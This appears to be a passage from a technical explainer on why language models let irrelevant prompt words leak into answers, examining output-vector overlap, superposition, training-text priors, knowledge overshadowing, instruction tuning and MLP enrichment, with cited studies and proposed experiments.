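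$$z_{\text{king}} + z_{\text{woman}} = z_{\text{queen}} + z_{\text{man}}$$

If either "king" or "woman" would be a correct continuation of a prompt and the model gives each a logit of 5, the logits of "queen" and "man" must also average 5. At least one of these unwanted words is then at least as likely as the correct ones.

This limit probably explains little of the leakage, because models can still represent a wide range of output distributions. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to make any single token the most likely one, whatever the size of the vocabulary. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that a width of $2k$ is necessary and sufficient to represent every choice of $k$ equally likely tokens. A model of width 4,096 could thus spread its probability evenly over any 2,048 job titles without favouring "school".

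Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the limit on real text. He counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 stretches of text in the Pythia models' training data. Then he fitted logits to these counts, constrained only by the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The fit came far closer to the true frequencies than even the largest Pythia model did, so the width could not explain most of the models' errors. However, the sample was small compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions each model made in training. Models may also fail to learn what their width allows. Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the training signal, measured by size, is lost on the way back through the output layer.

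### Interference between features

Crowding may be worse inside the model, which can have many more features to represent than there are tokens in the vocabulary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually all present represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their vectors arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

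Overlap between feature directions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, which is a cosine of 0.31, so when one feature is present, each of its neighbours seems to be present at 31% strength. The network can filter out a single false signal of this size by subtracting a threshold, such as 0.35, and setting negative results to zero. But if both neighbours of a feature are present, their false signals add up to 0.62 and pass the threshold. The final step of a language model has no such filter, because a logit is a plain dot product.

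Interference also creates connections that the model has no use for. In these small networks, the effective connection between two features is the dot product of their directions, so any two overlapping features are connected. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the useless connections interference weights. The researchers trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex network, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so discarding small weights would not remove them all. The researchers describe these results as very preliminary.

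Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found an example in a real, if very small, transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the strongest direct connection from the last token, "IN", to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This rarely matters, because contributions from other parts of the model outweigh it. By the researchers' estimate, the connection has about a thousandth of the effect on the model's predictions that the most effective connections from "IN" have. When they removed the least effective 70% of all the model's connections, including those that lead into and out of the features of its MLP layer, the prediction loss rose by only 0.01 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.)

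Accidental interference of this kind is a poor explanation for leakage. It connects unrelated tokens, and the connections differ between training runs, whereas leaked words are related in meaning to the concept word, and Gonen and colleagues found leakage in all 13 models they tested. But the small transformer does suggest why a meaningful overlap could have more effect than an accidental one. Training would push the rest of the model to suppress "utions" after "IN" much more strongly than "school" after "works as a".

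### Overlap that reflects meaning

The vectors of related words probably overlap because the overlap helps the model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and restore lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Related words often appear together in real text, and the networks learned to use this. The vectors for "December" and "Christmas" came to point partly in the same direction, so the presence of "December" helped to restore "Christmas". For 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the network restored the word better with its context than on its own. When the context was typical of the Beatles but the name was absent, a threshold suppressed most false signals.

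Words formed clear clusters by meaning when the networks compressed them into 200 dimensions. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training penalised large weights, as language-model training often does. The vectors for "yellow" and "bus" could overlap in the same way, and leakage would occur when the false signal from that overlap reaches the output. These networks do not predict the next token, though, so the experiment shows how such an overlap could arise, not that it causes leakage.

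Two studies changed the vectors of words inside language models and measured the side effects. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, defined 28 directions of meaning in Google's Gemma 3 models using the average difference between the vectors of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel". Many pairs of directions were almost at right angles, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The cosines had a correlation of 0.76 with the associations that people reported in a survey.

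The researchers then shifted the input vector of a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length and asked whether the model associated winter more with "kind" or with "cruel". The shift changed the answer in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs, the average change was about 10 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models.

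Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern when they changed internal vectors in Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. They changed the residual stream only at the positions of the word, so later layers had to carry the effect to the answer. Shifting "piano" towards "beautiful", for instance, would tend to make the model call it "soft". The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the intended effects. The larger model therefore seems to be less sensitive to such changes in general, rather than to have features that are further apart.

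These experiments show that moving a word's vector along one direction affects the model's judgements of that word along overlapping directions, but they do not prove that the overlap causes the effect. If people write that beautiful things are kind, a model may learn overlapping directions for beauty and kindness and, separately, learn to treat beautiful things as kind in its later layers. The cosine between the directions would then predict the side effect without causing it. The models also had to judge the same word that the researchers had changed, whereas in a leakage prompt the concept word is irrelevant to the question.

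### A test with animals and numbers

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested output overlap using words with no obvious relation in meaning. In subliminal learning, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too. One proposed explanation is that certain animals and numbers are linked through their output vectors. Velmurugan looked for this link in models without training them further.

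The test used 18 animals and the 1,110 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary for numbers of one to three digits. In each prompt, Velmurugan told the model that it loved a particular number and thought about it all the time, then asked for its favourite animal. For each animal, Velmurugan compared the cosine between the output vectors of the number and the animal with the log-probability of the animal as the answer, across all the numbers. If overlap drives the answer, numbers with a higher cosine should make the animal more likely.

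The correlation was positive but weak, averaging 0.188 in the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.108 in the one with 70 billion. These values account for about 3.5% and 1.2% of the variation. The correlation was lower in the larger model for 14 of the 18 animals, and the 95% interval for the average change ran from −0.127 to −0.035. Some of the correlation was not specific to the animal. After Velmurugan subtracted the correlation obtained with the other animals' vectors, 0.155 was left in the smaller model and 0.046 in the larger one.

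A second experiment used activation patching to test when the number's influence reaches the last position, from which the model answers. Velmurugan ran two prompts with different numbers and copied the internal vector at that position from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient). The donor coefficient measures how closely the final animal score then follows the donor's number. It is near 0 if the copied vector has no influence and near 1 if the score follows the donor's number completely.

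| Depth at which the vector was copied | Donor coefficient, 8 billion | Donor coefficient, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.773 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| about 90% | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| about 97% | 0.974 | 0.984 |

Halfway through the 70-billion-parameter model, the vector at the last position already largely controls the answer, while in the 8-billion-parameter model it has hardly any control by the halfway point. The larger model has 80 layers and the smaller one 32, but the difference remains with exactly eight layers left in each (0.948 against 0.592). In two checks, copying a vector into its own run changed nothing, and mismatching the donor numbers gave coefficients near zero. An earlier formula for donor control had failed a check of this kind on the smaller model, and Velmurugan replaced it before collecting any results from the larger one.

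The weak correlations are the main evidence against output overlap as a full explanation. The patching results are harder to interpret. They show that the larger model has moved the relevant information to the last position by the halfway point, but it could still affect the answer through overlapping output vectors at the end. Velmurugan concludes only that fixed vectors cannot be the full explanation, and does not identify which heads or features are responsible.

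The test may also understate the role of overlap in ordinary leakage. The cosines between animal and number vectors are probably all small, which makes it hard for them to predict much, while the vectors of related words such as "koala" and "eucalyptus" may overlap far more.

Velmurugan also found a pitfall in measuring such associations. Llama has a single token for each of these numbers, but the Qwen3 models split "087" into three, so the log-probability of the whole number is the sum over its digits. Velmurugan checked whether the numbers that became more likely after a prompt about an animal were also the ones that made the animal more likely. For three-digit numbers, there was no positive correlation in either of two small Qwen3 models (−0.050 and −0.048).

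When Velmurugan mixed numbers of different lengths and averaged the score per token, the correlations became positive, at 0.097 and 0.233. They turned slightly negative again after a correction for length. One-, two- and three-digit numbers had different average scores in both directions, which produced a positive correlation across the mixed set that did not exist among numbers of the same length. Studies of leakage could find a spurious correlation in the same way, because many answers, such as "school bus driver", consist of several tokens. Comparing answers of the same length, or measuring only the first token, avoids this problem.

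### Words with several senses

A token has the same input vector whatever it means in the sentence. The vector for "lamb" represents both the animal and the meat, so it can overlap with the vectors for "sheep" and "roast". Later layers must resolve which sense applies. If they do this incompletely, the other sense remains in the residual stream and can raise the logits of words related to it.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models select a sense of an ambiguous word, using sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two internal vectors for the shared word and compared it with people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in ratings for the model with 14 million parameters, 52% for the one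 with 410 million and 60% for the one with 6.9 billion. The equivalent figure for human raters was 64%.

Certain attention heads help select the sense of "lamb" by reading from "marinated" or "friendly" at the position of "lamb". In the smallest model, one head gave the informative word 76% of its attention on average. When the researchers disabled such heads, the models, especially the smallest, separated the senses less well. The smallest model's heads also depended heavily on the informative word's position and on whether it was an adjective or a verb.

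This kind of selection works only when the informative word comes first, so Rivière and Trott used only sentences in which it did. In "gave him the green light", the informative word, "light", comes second. The vector at "light" can represent permission, but the vector at "green" still contains the colour, and any later head can read it. If later heads read from individual words as well as from the whole phrase, the leaks from idioms are to be expected. Selection can fail in this way even if the output vectors of different words do not overlap.

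### What overlap predicts and how to test it

If output overlap alone causes the lift, the lift of every token follows from one formula:

$$\text{lift}(w) = c \; u_{\text{yellow}} \cdot u_w$$

Here $c$ is the amount of "yellow" content that reaches the end of the prompt. Changing the sentence can change $c$ but not the ranking of the tokens. "He likes yellow", "He hates yellow" and "The wall behind him is yellow" should therefore all favour the same words in the same order. The experiment with Henry's koalas fits this prediction, but a stored association that ignores who likes what would also explain the result.

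Overlap is also symmetric, so for the same $c$, "bus" in a prompt should raise "yellow" as much as "yellow" raises "bus". A stored association can work in only one direction. In Velmurugan's data, the two directions agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.109 and 0.085 in the two Llama models. But some numbers are more common than others regardless of the animal, which would weaken the agreement even if overlap were the only cause.

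A more decisive test is to remove the overlap and see whether the lift disappears. In the example above, the output vector of "school" has a cosine of 0.4 with that of "yellow". Subtracting the shared part gives

$$u'_{\text{school}} = u_{\text{school}} - 0.4\, u_{\text{yellow}}$$

This vector is at right angles to "yellow". The edit also changes the logit of "school" in the control prompt, so one has to measure the lift again with both prompts. The result depends on what the model writes into the final residual stream. If it writes three units of "yellow", the lift depends entirely on the overlap. If an MLP layer instead writes 1.2 units along the output vector of "school" itself, most of the lift survives:

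| Edit to the output vector of "school" | Lift if the model writes "yellow" | Lift if the model writes "school" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Remove the overlap with "yellow" | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random change of the same size | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |

The random change tests whether just any edit would remove the lift, but this test is easy to pass because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to everything the model writes. A stricter comparison would remove an equally large overlap with another word, such as "teacher". If that reduced the lift just as much, the effect would not be specific to "yellow".

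Similar edits can test the other two places. One would change the input vector of "yellow" without changing the output vectors to test input overlap, and remove the shared direction from the residual stream at the position of "yellow" to test internal features. Any of these edits could also remove something useful. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that removes much of the overlap between directions, the vectors matched human judgements about 20% less well. It would therefore be worth checking that the edited model can still complete sentences in which the link is appropriate, such as "In America, the big yellow vehicle that takes children to class is a".

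## Next-token priors learned from training text

A model could also link "yellow" to "school" simply because its training text does. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token of existing text, so any regularity in that text can shape its answers. The word "prior" can refer to three of these regularities:

- Token frequency is how common a token is in the corpus as a whole. "The" is near the top of any English list, and "school" is far more common than "welder".
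- The slot prior is how common a token is in this particular position, after "He works as a". "The" hardly ever occurs there, while "teacher" often does.
- The corpus association is how much more common a token becomes in this position when the preceding text has mentioned yellow.

With $s$ for the slot and $c$ for the concept word, the log-probability of a token $w$ splits into three corresponding terms:

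$$\log P(w\mid s,c) = \underbrace{\log P(w)}_{\text{frequency}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(w\mid s)}{P(w)}}_{\text{slot}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(w\mid s,c)}{P(w\mid s)}}_{\text{concept word}}$$

The control prompt has the same slot but no concept word, so it has only the first two terms, token frequency and the slot prior. These cancel when one prompt's terms are subtracted from the other's, so they cannot produce a lift by themselves. The lift equals the third term, apart from a constant that is the same for every token.

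### How priors decide which words surface

Although the first two priors produce no lift, they largely determine which lifted words appear in the output. If the other logits stay the same, a lift of $\ell$ changes a token's probability from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\ell}}{1-p+p\,e^{\ell}}$$

| Probability in the control prompt | After a lift of 2 | After a lift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 86% |
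| 1% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

Adding 2 to a word's logit raises its probability from 1% to about 6.9%, but a word that starts at 0.01% reaches only about 0.07%, and an experimenter who samples ten answers per prompt will almost certainly never see it.

Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable word. Suppose "teacher" has a probability of 10% in the control prompt and "school" has 1%. A lift of 2 raises "school" to 6.9%, but "teacher" still has 9.4% and is still the output. "School" would need a lift of more than 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. If "teacher" had started at 5%, a lift of just over 1.6 would have been enough. Two models with the same lift can therefore have different Leak-Rates just because the top word in the control prompt is more probable in one of them.

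### Components that encode frequency

Some information about token frequency is in identifiable neurons. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found neurons in the last MLP layer that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons move the output towards or away from the token frequency distribution, which the models default to when they are very uncertain.

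This slightly qualifies the claim that frequency cancels out. If "yellow" makes the model less sure of the next token, these neurons may respond differently in the two prompts. The resulting lift would be

$$\text{lift}(w) = \Delta a \,\log f(w)$$

where $f(w)$ is the token's frequency and $\Delta a$ is the change in the neurons' combined strength. With $\Delta a = 0.1$, a token ten times as common as another would gain 0.23 more. Such a lift favours common words of every kind, not words related to yellow, so a plot of lift against log frequency would reveal it.

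Stolfo and colleagues also studied "entropy neurons", which change the model's confidence with little effect on the ranking of tokens. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen directions, out of 768, that have almost no direct effect on any logit. However, they increase $\sigma$ in the final normalisation, which shrinks the differences between all logits, including any difference made by "yellow". Direct logit attribution with $\sigma$ held fixed misses this effect.

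The simplest slot prior depends only on the last token. For example, some words are likely after "a" whatever came before. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found that the input vector of "a" and the output vectors do not supply this prior by themselves through the direct term in the logit formula. With only the trained vectors and the normalisation in place, a Pythia model's predictions did not closely follow the frequencies of word pairs. The correlation reached 0.986 when the researchers searched the model's other weights for a subset that helped, even though those weights were random. The search is itself a kind of training, so this result doesn't show where a normal model computes the prior, but it does suggest that the vectors hold most of the necessary information and need only a simple transformation between them.

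Language models also favour common words too strongly. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that they gave common words higher probabilities than the counts of five-word sequences in the training text justified. In a prompt about a man's job, this bias would favour common words over rarer words associated with yellow, so it should usually hide leakage.

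### Spurious about people, real in text

The corpus association could make "school" more likely even if the model works as intended, because writers who mention a favourite colour just before a job may do so for a reason. Some will be setting up a joke, a riddle or a character built around the colour yellow. A good predictor of text should allow for those cases, and so give jobs associated with yellow a higher probability than their share of real employment.

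Gonen and colleagues define leakage relative to natural text, so a model that links yellow to school buses only as often as writers do is not leaking in that sense. But Leak-Rate does not include this comparison, and a human trying to write connected prose would probably score above 50% too. A fairer baseline would be the Leak-Rate of people who complete the same prompts, or of real continuations from a corpus.

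Some outputs are hard to defend as good predictions of text. When told that John likes tigers, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote that John's father was working "as a tiger in a zoo". Gonen and colleagues note that leaks often read as forced or nonsensical, like something from a children's story. Training corpora surely contain children's stories, so a model could learn to write this way from them. But if it does so when nothing else in the prompt suggests a children's story, it has probably given those texts too much weight.

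In one version of this defence, the model infers a personality. The experiment by Chen and colleagues with Henry's koalas and Michael's favourite food counts against that version, because Henry's tastes are no evidence about Michael's. In another version, the model predicts that the text will stay on its topic. A passage that has mentioned koalas is more likely than most to mention eucalyptus, whoever the next sentence is about, so changing the name has little effect on the prediction. The effect doesn't require a person who likes something. Michaelov and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment on BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. BERT was more likely to complete "I want to become a" with "pilot" when the word "airplane" came before it than when there was no extra word or a word such as "table".

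A test of topic continuity would have to break the topic instead of changing the person. A prompt could state that the two sentences come from different books, or present them as separate items in a list of unrelated examples. In real text, the association should be much weaker across such a boundary. If a model leaked just as much across it, topic continuity would be a poor explanation. The secret-word experiment by Holtzman and West partly does this, because the models were supposed to keep any influence of the word out of their stories. But those models had been trained further after pretraining, and the argument from sound text prediction applies most directly to base models.

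### Comparing a model with its corpus

A more direct test is to count. If a model's training corpus is public, one can calculate how much the mention of yellow changes the next word in the corpus ($D$) and compare this with the change in the model ($M$):

$$\text{excess}(w) = \log\frac{P_M(w\mid s,c)}{P_M(w\mid s)} - \log\frac{P_D(w\mid s,c)}{P_D(w\mid s)}$$

Suppose "school" follows 0.2% of all occurrences of "He works as a" in the corpus, but 0.6% (6 of 1,000) of those that come soon after a mention of yellow. The concept word then triples the rate. If the same word raises the model's probability of "school" tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, the excess is the natural logarithm of 10/3, or about 1.2. With only six cases, the true rate after yellow could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.3%, but even the upper end is below the model's 2%.

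An excess near zero would support the view that the model has learned its text correctly. A clearly positive excess would suggest that something in the model amplifies the association, such as overlapping vectors or an attention head that reads too much from "yellow", but it would not identify which. A positive excess can also arise without such a fault, because models generalise from "loves yellow" to "likes yellow" and from "his job is" to "he works as". The counts should therefore include such paraphrases.

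The choice of counting method can decide the result in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the infini-gram, which estimates the next word from the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus:

$$P_\infty(w\mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{longest matching ending followed by } w)}{\text{count}(\text{longest matching ending})}$$

For "He likes yellow. He works as a", the longest match may well begin after "yellow". The count then excludes the concept word, so the corpus shows no association and any lift in the model looks like an excess. Counting passages in which "yellow" appears within, say, 50 words before the slot avoids this problem but includes many unrelated mentions.

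In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used both methods on a link that models ought to learn. They prompted OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, with phrases such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next word was a past form ("was", "were") or a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). In samples of the training data, they counted how often each verb form followed the exact phrase and how often it shared a sentence with the year. They also built a baseline that ignored the year and used only the overall frequency of the verb forms.

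The models' probabilities matched both sets of counts better than they matched the baseline, by 0.12 nats for the exact phrase and 0.33 for shared sentences. The models had therefore learned the association, not just which verbs are common. When training moved on to a second collection of text, the year at which the models switched from past to present went from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. The counts moved in the same direction. The study did not test whether the models' response to the year was stronger than the counts justified.

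There is some evidence that language models can exaggerate the associations between gender and occupation in their training text. For *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the training corpus of the first OLMo model, and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then generated over 3 million texts about the same occupations with the base model and two tuned versions. The average distance from an even gender split was 25 percentage points in the corpus (equivalent to 75% to 25%) and 35 points in the base model's texts (85% to 15%).

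Part of this difference may come from the method. The researchers discarded generated texts that mentioned both genders but describe no such filter for the corpus. In a sentence like "The nurse told him to wait", "him" counts as a male word for nurses even though it refers to someone else. Such mistakes pull the corpus figures towards an even split and make the model look more extreme by comparison.

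Michaelov and colleagues tested relatedness in meaning more generally. For tens of thousands of words in sentences absent from the training data, they predicted the model's log-probability from the word's frequency, its probability given the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the earlier words of the sentence. Similarity still had a positive effect after they accounted for the other two, and the effect persisted throughout training in every model. Widespread leakage would produce this effect, but so would good prediction, because real sentences stay on topic over more than five words and counts of five-word sequences cannot capture that.

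None of these studies compared the leakage from an irrelevant word such as "yellow" with what natural text would warrant, so the claim that leakage exceeds that level rests mainly on how strange the outputs look.

### When a frequent pattern overrides a stated condition

A strong prior can also cause the opposite error, in which a relevant word has too little effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. Condition $A$ overshadows condition $B$ if the answer is almost the same with or without $B$:

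$$P(y\mid A,B) \approx P(y\mid A)$$

Overshadowing means that a relevant word has a lift near zero, and leakage means that an irrelevant word has a lift well above zero.

When Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, had 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. This part of the study used only five prompts, and the failures were partial. When asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo gave mostly male names, though one belonged to a footballer.

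The controlled experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one pattern was far more common than another. In one task, many events had the same location as the answer and a single event had a different one. The researchers then asked about the rare case, whose correct answer was always in the training data. They calculated the error rate by dividing how often the model wrongly gave the common answer by how often it gave that answer correctly for the common case. When the common pattern was 10 times as frequent, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's error rate was 46% for times, 51% for locations and 73% for questions containing "not". At a ratio of 100 to 1, the rates were 71%, 74% and 83%.

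In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models on random token sequences so that they could control every frequency. The error rate $R$ rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio $P$:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Similar formulas held for model size and for the length of the whole prompt relative to the overshadowed part. Fitted on the random sequences, the formulas predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%. The straight line has to end somewhere, because the rate reached 100% in some of the 2024 experiments. The effect of size also looks modest within a single family. In the 2024 experiments on random sequences, the average rate in the Pythia models went from 77% at 160 million parameters to 82% at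 2.8 billion.

An example with GPT-4o shows the effect of length. Asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model gave the chance of finding the cat alive as 0%. When the prompt described the rest of the experiment at greater length, the model answered 50%, although the cat was still dead at the start.

A direct statement of the facts can fail in the same way. Van Adrichem and colleagues specified the current year in the prompt, using 351 different years. When asked what year it was, the models gave the specified year in 94.6% of cases. But the verb tenses they chose after "In 1960 there" and similar phrases matched the specified year in only 1.7% of cases. Specifying the year hardly changed the link between years and tenses that the models had learned.

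Overshadowing shows that a word's influence on the output depends on how often the model has seen the patterns around it, as well as on its relevance. That makes leakage less surprising but doesn't explain where the lift comes from. The two errors can also occur together. Gonen and colleagues suggest that strong associations with one part of a question could override a more important part. For example, if a model completed "He likes yellow and trained as a surgeon. He works as a" with "school bus driver", the error would combine leakage from "yellow" with overshadowing of "surgeon".

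The same measure can correct one error and worsen the other. To reduce overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues hide the neglected word, run the prompt again and subtract the second set of log-probabilities from the first:

$$\log P(y\mid \text{full prompt}) - \log P(y\mid \text{prompt with the word hidden})$$

This removes most of the prior and leaves the word's own effect. On tasks that ask for a proverb with an unusual ending, the method raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 chat model from 28.8% to 41.9%. But if the hidden word were "yellow", the formula would rank jobs by their lift and so favour the leaked answer. The method helps only if it picks out words that ought to matter.

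### Why instruction tuning might raise leakage

The instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base models. Gonen and colleagues suggest this is because leaked answers are less generic and seem more informative, qualities that tuning may reward. "School bus driver" does sound like a better answer than "teacher". The idea is plausible, but it could mean several things, some of which involve no change in lift.

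Tuning might simply make generic answers less likely. In the earlier example, "teacher" started at 10% and "school" at 1%, and a lift of 2 was not enough to change the greedy answer. If tuning halves the probability of "teacher" and spreads the difference over many other jobs, the same lift makes "school" the top candidate. Alternatively, tuning might teach the model that every detail in a prompt is there for a purpose, which is usually true of instructions. That would increase the lift itself. A third possibility has nothing to do with specific answers. If tuning makes the model more confident in general, all differences between logits grow, as they do at a lower temperature. These explanations predict different changes from the base model to the tuned one:

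| What tuning changes | Logits in the control prompt | Lift from "yellow" | Lift from relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic answers become less likely | Generic jobs fall | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Every detail counts for more | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
| The model becomes more confident | All differences grow by the same factor | Grows by that factor | Grows by that factor |

The evidence on whether instruction tuning makes models more confident is mixed. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the OLMo 2 models gave their preferred answer for the current year a probability of about 6% before instruction tuning and 50–60% after it. A version tuned on data without any years still reached 19%, so some of the increase probably came from learning to answer questions at all. But Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*,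 found that after tuning, an OLMo 3 model was less certain of each next token when it wrote short narratives about workers. Each study used different prompts for its base and tuned models, which could account for some of the changes.

Gadhia and colleagues also found that tuning can shift a prior in ways that simple counts of the tuning data do not predict. When the prompt left out the worker's gender, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times those of the base model after the first stage of tuning and 3.1 times after two more stages. Yet in the first stage's data, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations studied were associated with men. Finding no yellow school buses in the tuning data would therefore not rule out tuning as a cause.

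The simplest test would use OLMo 3, because its developers have released the model after each stage of tuning. One would give every version the same prompts, record the logits of about a hundred jobs with and without "yellow" in the prompt, and see which row of the table matches the results. The prompts should also include relevant details, such as "He trained as a surgeon", to find out whether tuning increases the effect of everything in the prompt or only of irrelevant words.

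That would show what changed, but not whether rewarding specific answers caused the change. To test that, researchers could tune two copies of the same base model on pairs of answers, favoring the specific answer in one copy and the generic answer in the other. None of the answers should be related in meaning to irrelevant words in the prompt. If the first copy still leaked more than the second, a preference for specific answers would be enough to raise leakage, even though training had never rewarded a leaked answer. If the copies leaked equally, the more likely cause would be training that rewards answers for using the details of the prompt.

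## Associations stored in the weights

Counts from a training corpus can show that a model had the chance to learn a link between koalas and eucalyptus, but not where the network stores that link or how it produces the answer. The koala prompt doesn't contain "eucalyptus", so the model must supply the word from its weights. In one likely route, MLP layers add related content to the vector at "koalas", an attention head moves part of that content to the last position, and the output vectors convert it into a higher score for "eucalyptus".

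In its simplest form, an MLP layer computes

$$y = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ responds to, $v_i$ is the vector it adds, and $g$ is a function that suppresses negative responses. Because $k_i$ and $v_i$ are separate weights, a neuron can respond to "yellow" and add a vector that favours "bus", even if the vectors of the two words are at right angles and so have no overlap to connect them.

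Take the invented model in which a head reads from "yellow" with a weight of 0.3 and moves content that adds 4.0 to the logit of "school" per unit of weight. Suppose that 0.8 of the 4.0 comes from the input vector of "yellow" and 3.2 from what the MLP layers have added at that position:

$$\text{lift} = 0.3 \times (0.8 + 3.2) = 1.2$$

If the MLP layers had added nothing related to school, the lift would be only 0.24.

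### Evidence for enrichment

Most of the evidence comes from research on how models recall facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. At each layer, they compared the residual stream at the last token of the subject ("Beats Music") with the output vectors, then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

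The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Averaging the subject's input vectors gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related words must come from later processing. In GPT-2, setting the outputs of early MLP layers to zero at that position, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

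The words on these lists are associated with the subject but don't necessarily reflect facts about it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's list included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Such loose enrichment could well add an association with school buses at the position of "yellow". But the subjects were mostly names, and the models split many of them into fragments, such as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The input vector of a common word like "yellow" may already hold more of its associations than the vectors of such fragments do, which would leave less for the MLP layers to add.

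Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models, with 100 facts per model. Early MLP layers mattered most in most of the GPT and Llama models, but the tests disagreed about the Qwen models:

- The researchers added noise to the subject's vectors and then restored the clean output of one component at a time. Restoring early attention layers brought back much of the right answer's probability.
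- They restored the clean state but left one component's output corrupted. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this removed 84% of the benefit when the component was an important MLP layer and only 8% when it was an important attention layer.
- They set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. Blocking early attention layers caused a large drop in the number of related words among the model's top candidates.

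Choe and colleagues trust the test with zeroed outputs most, because information can bypass a single corrupted attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. But model family can't be the whole explanation. In the same test, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model also depended on early attention layers, while the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models depended on MLP layers. Qwen models also leak, so an experiment that changes only their MLP layers could miss part of the cause.

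### What a head takes from the enriched vector

Enrichment affects the answer only if the added information reaches the last position. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output at that position ranked the eventual answer above every other token for 68% of the sentences, compared with 31% for MLP layers. Yet in the vector at the subject's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The attention heads' matrices $W$ therefore bring out particular kinds of content, rather than just passing on whatever is most prominent in that vector.

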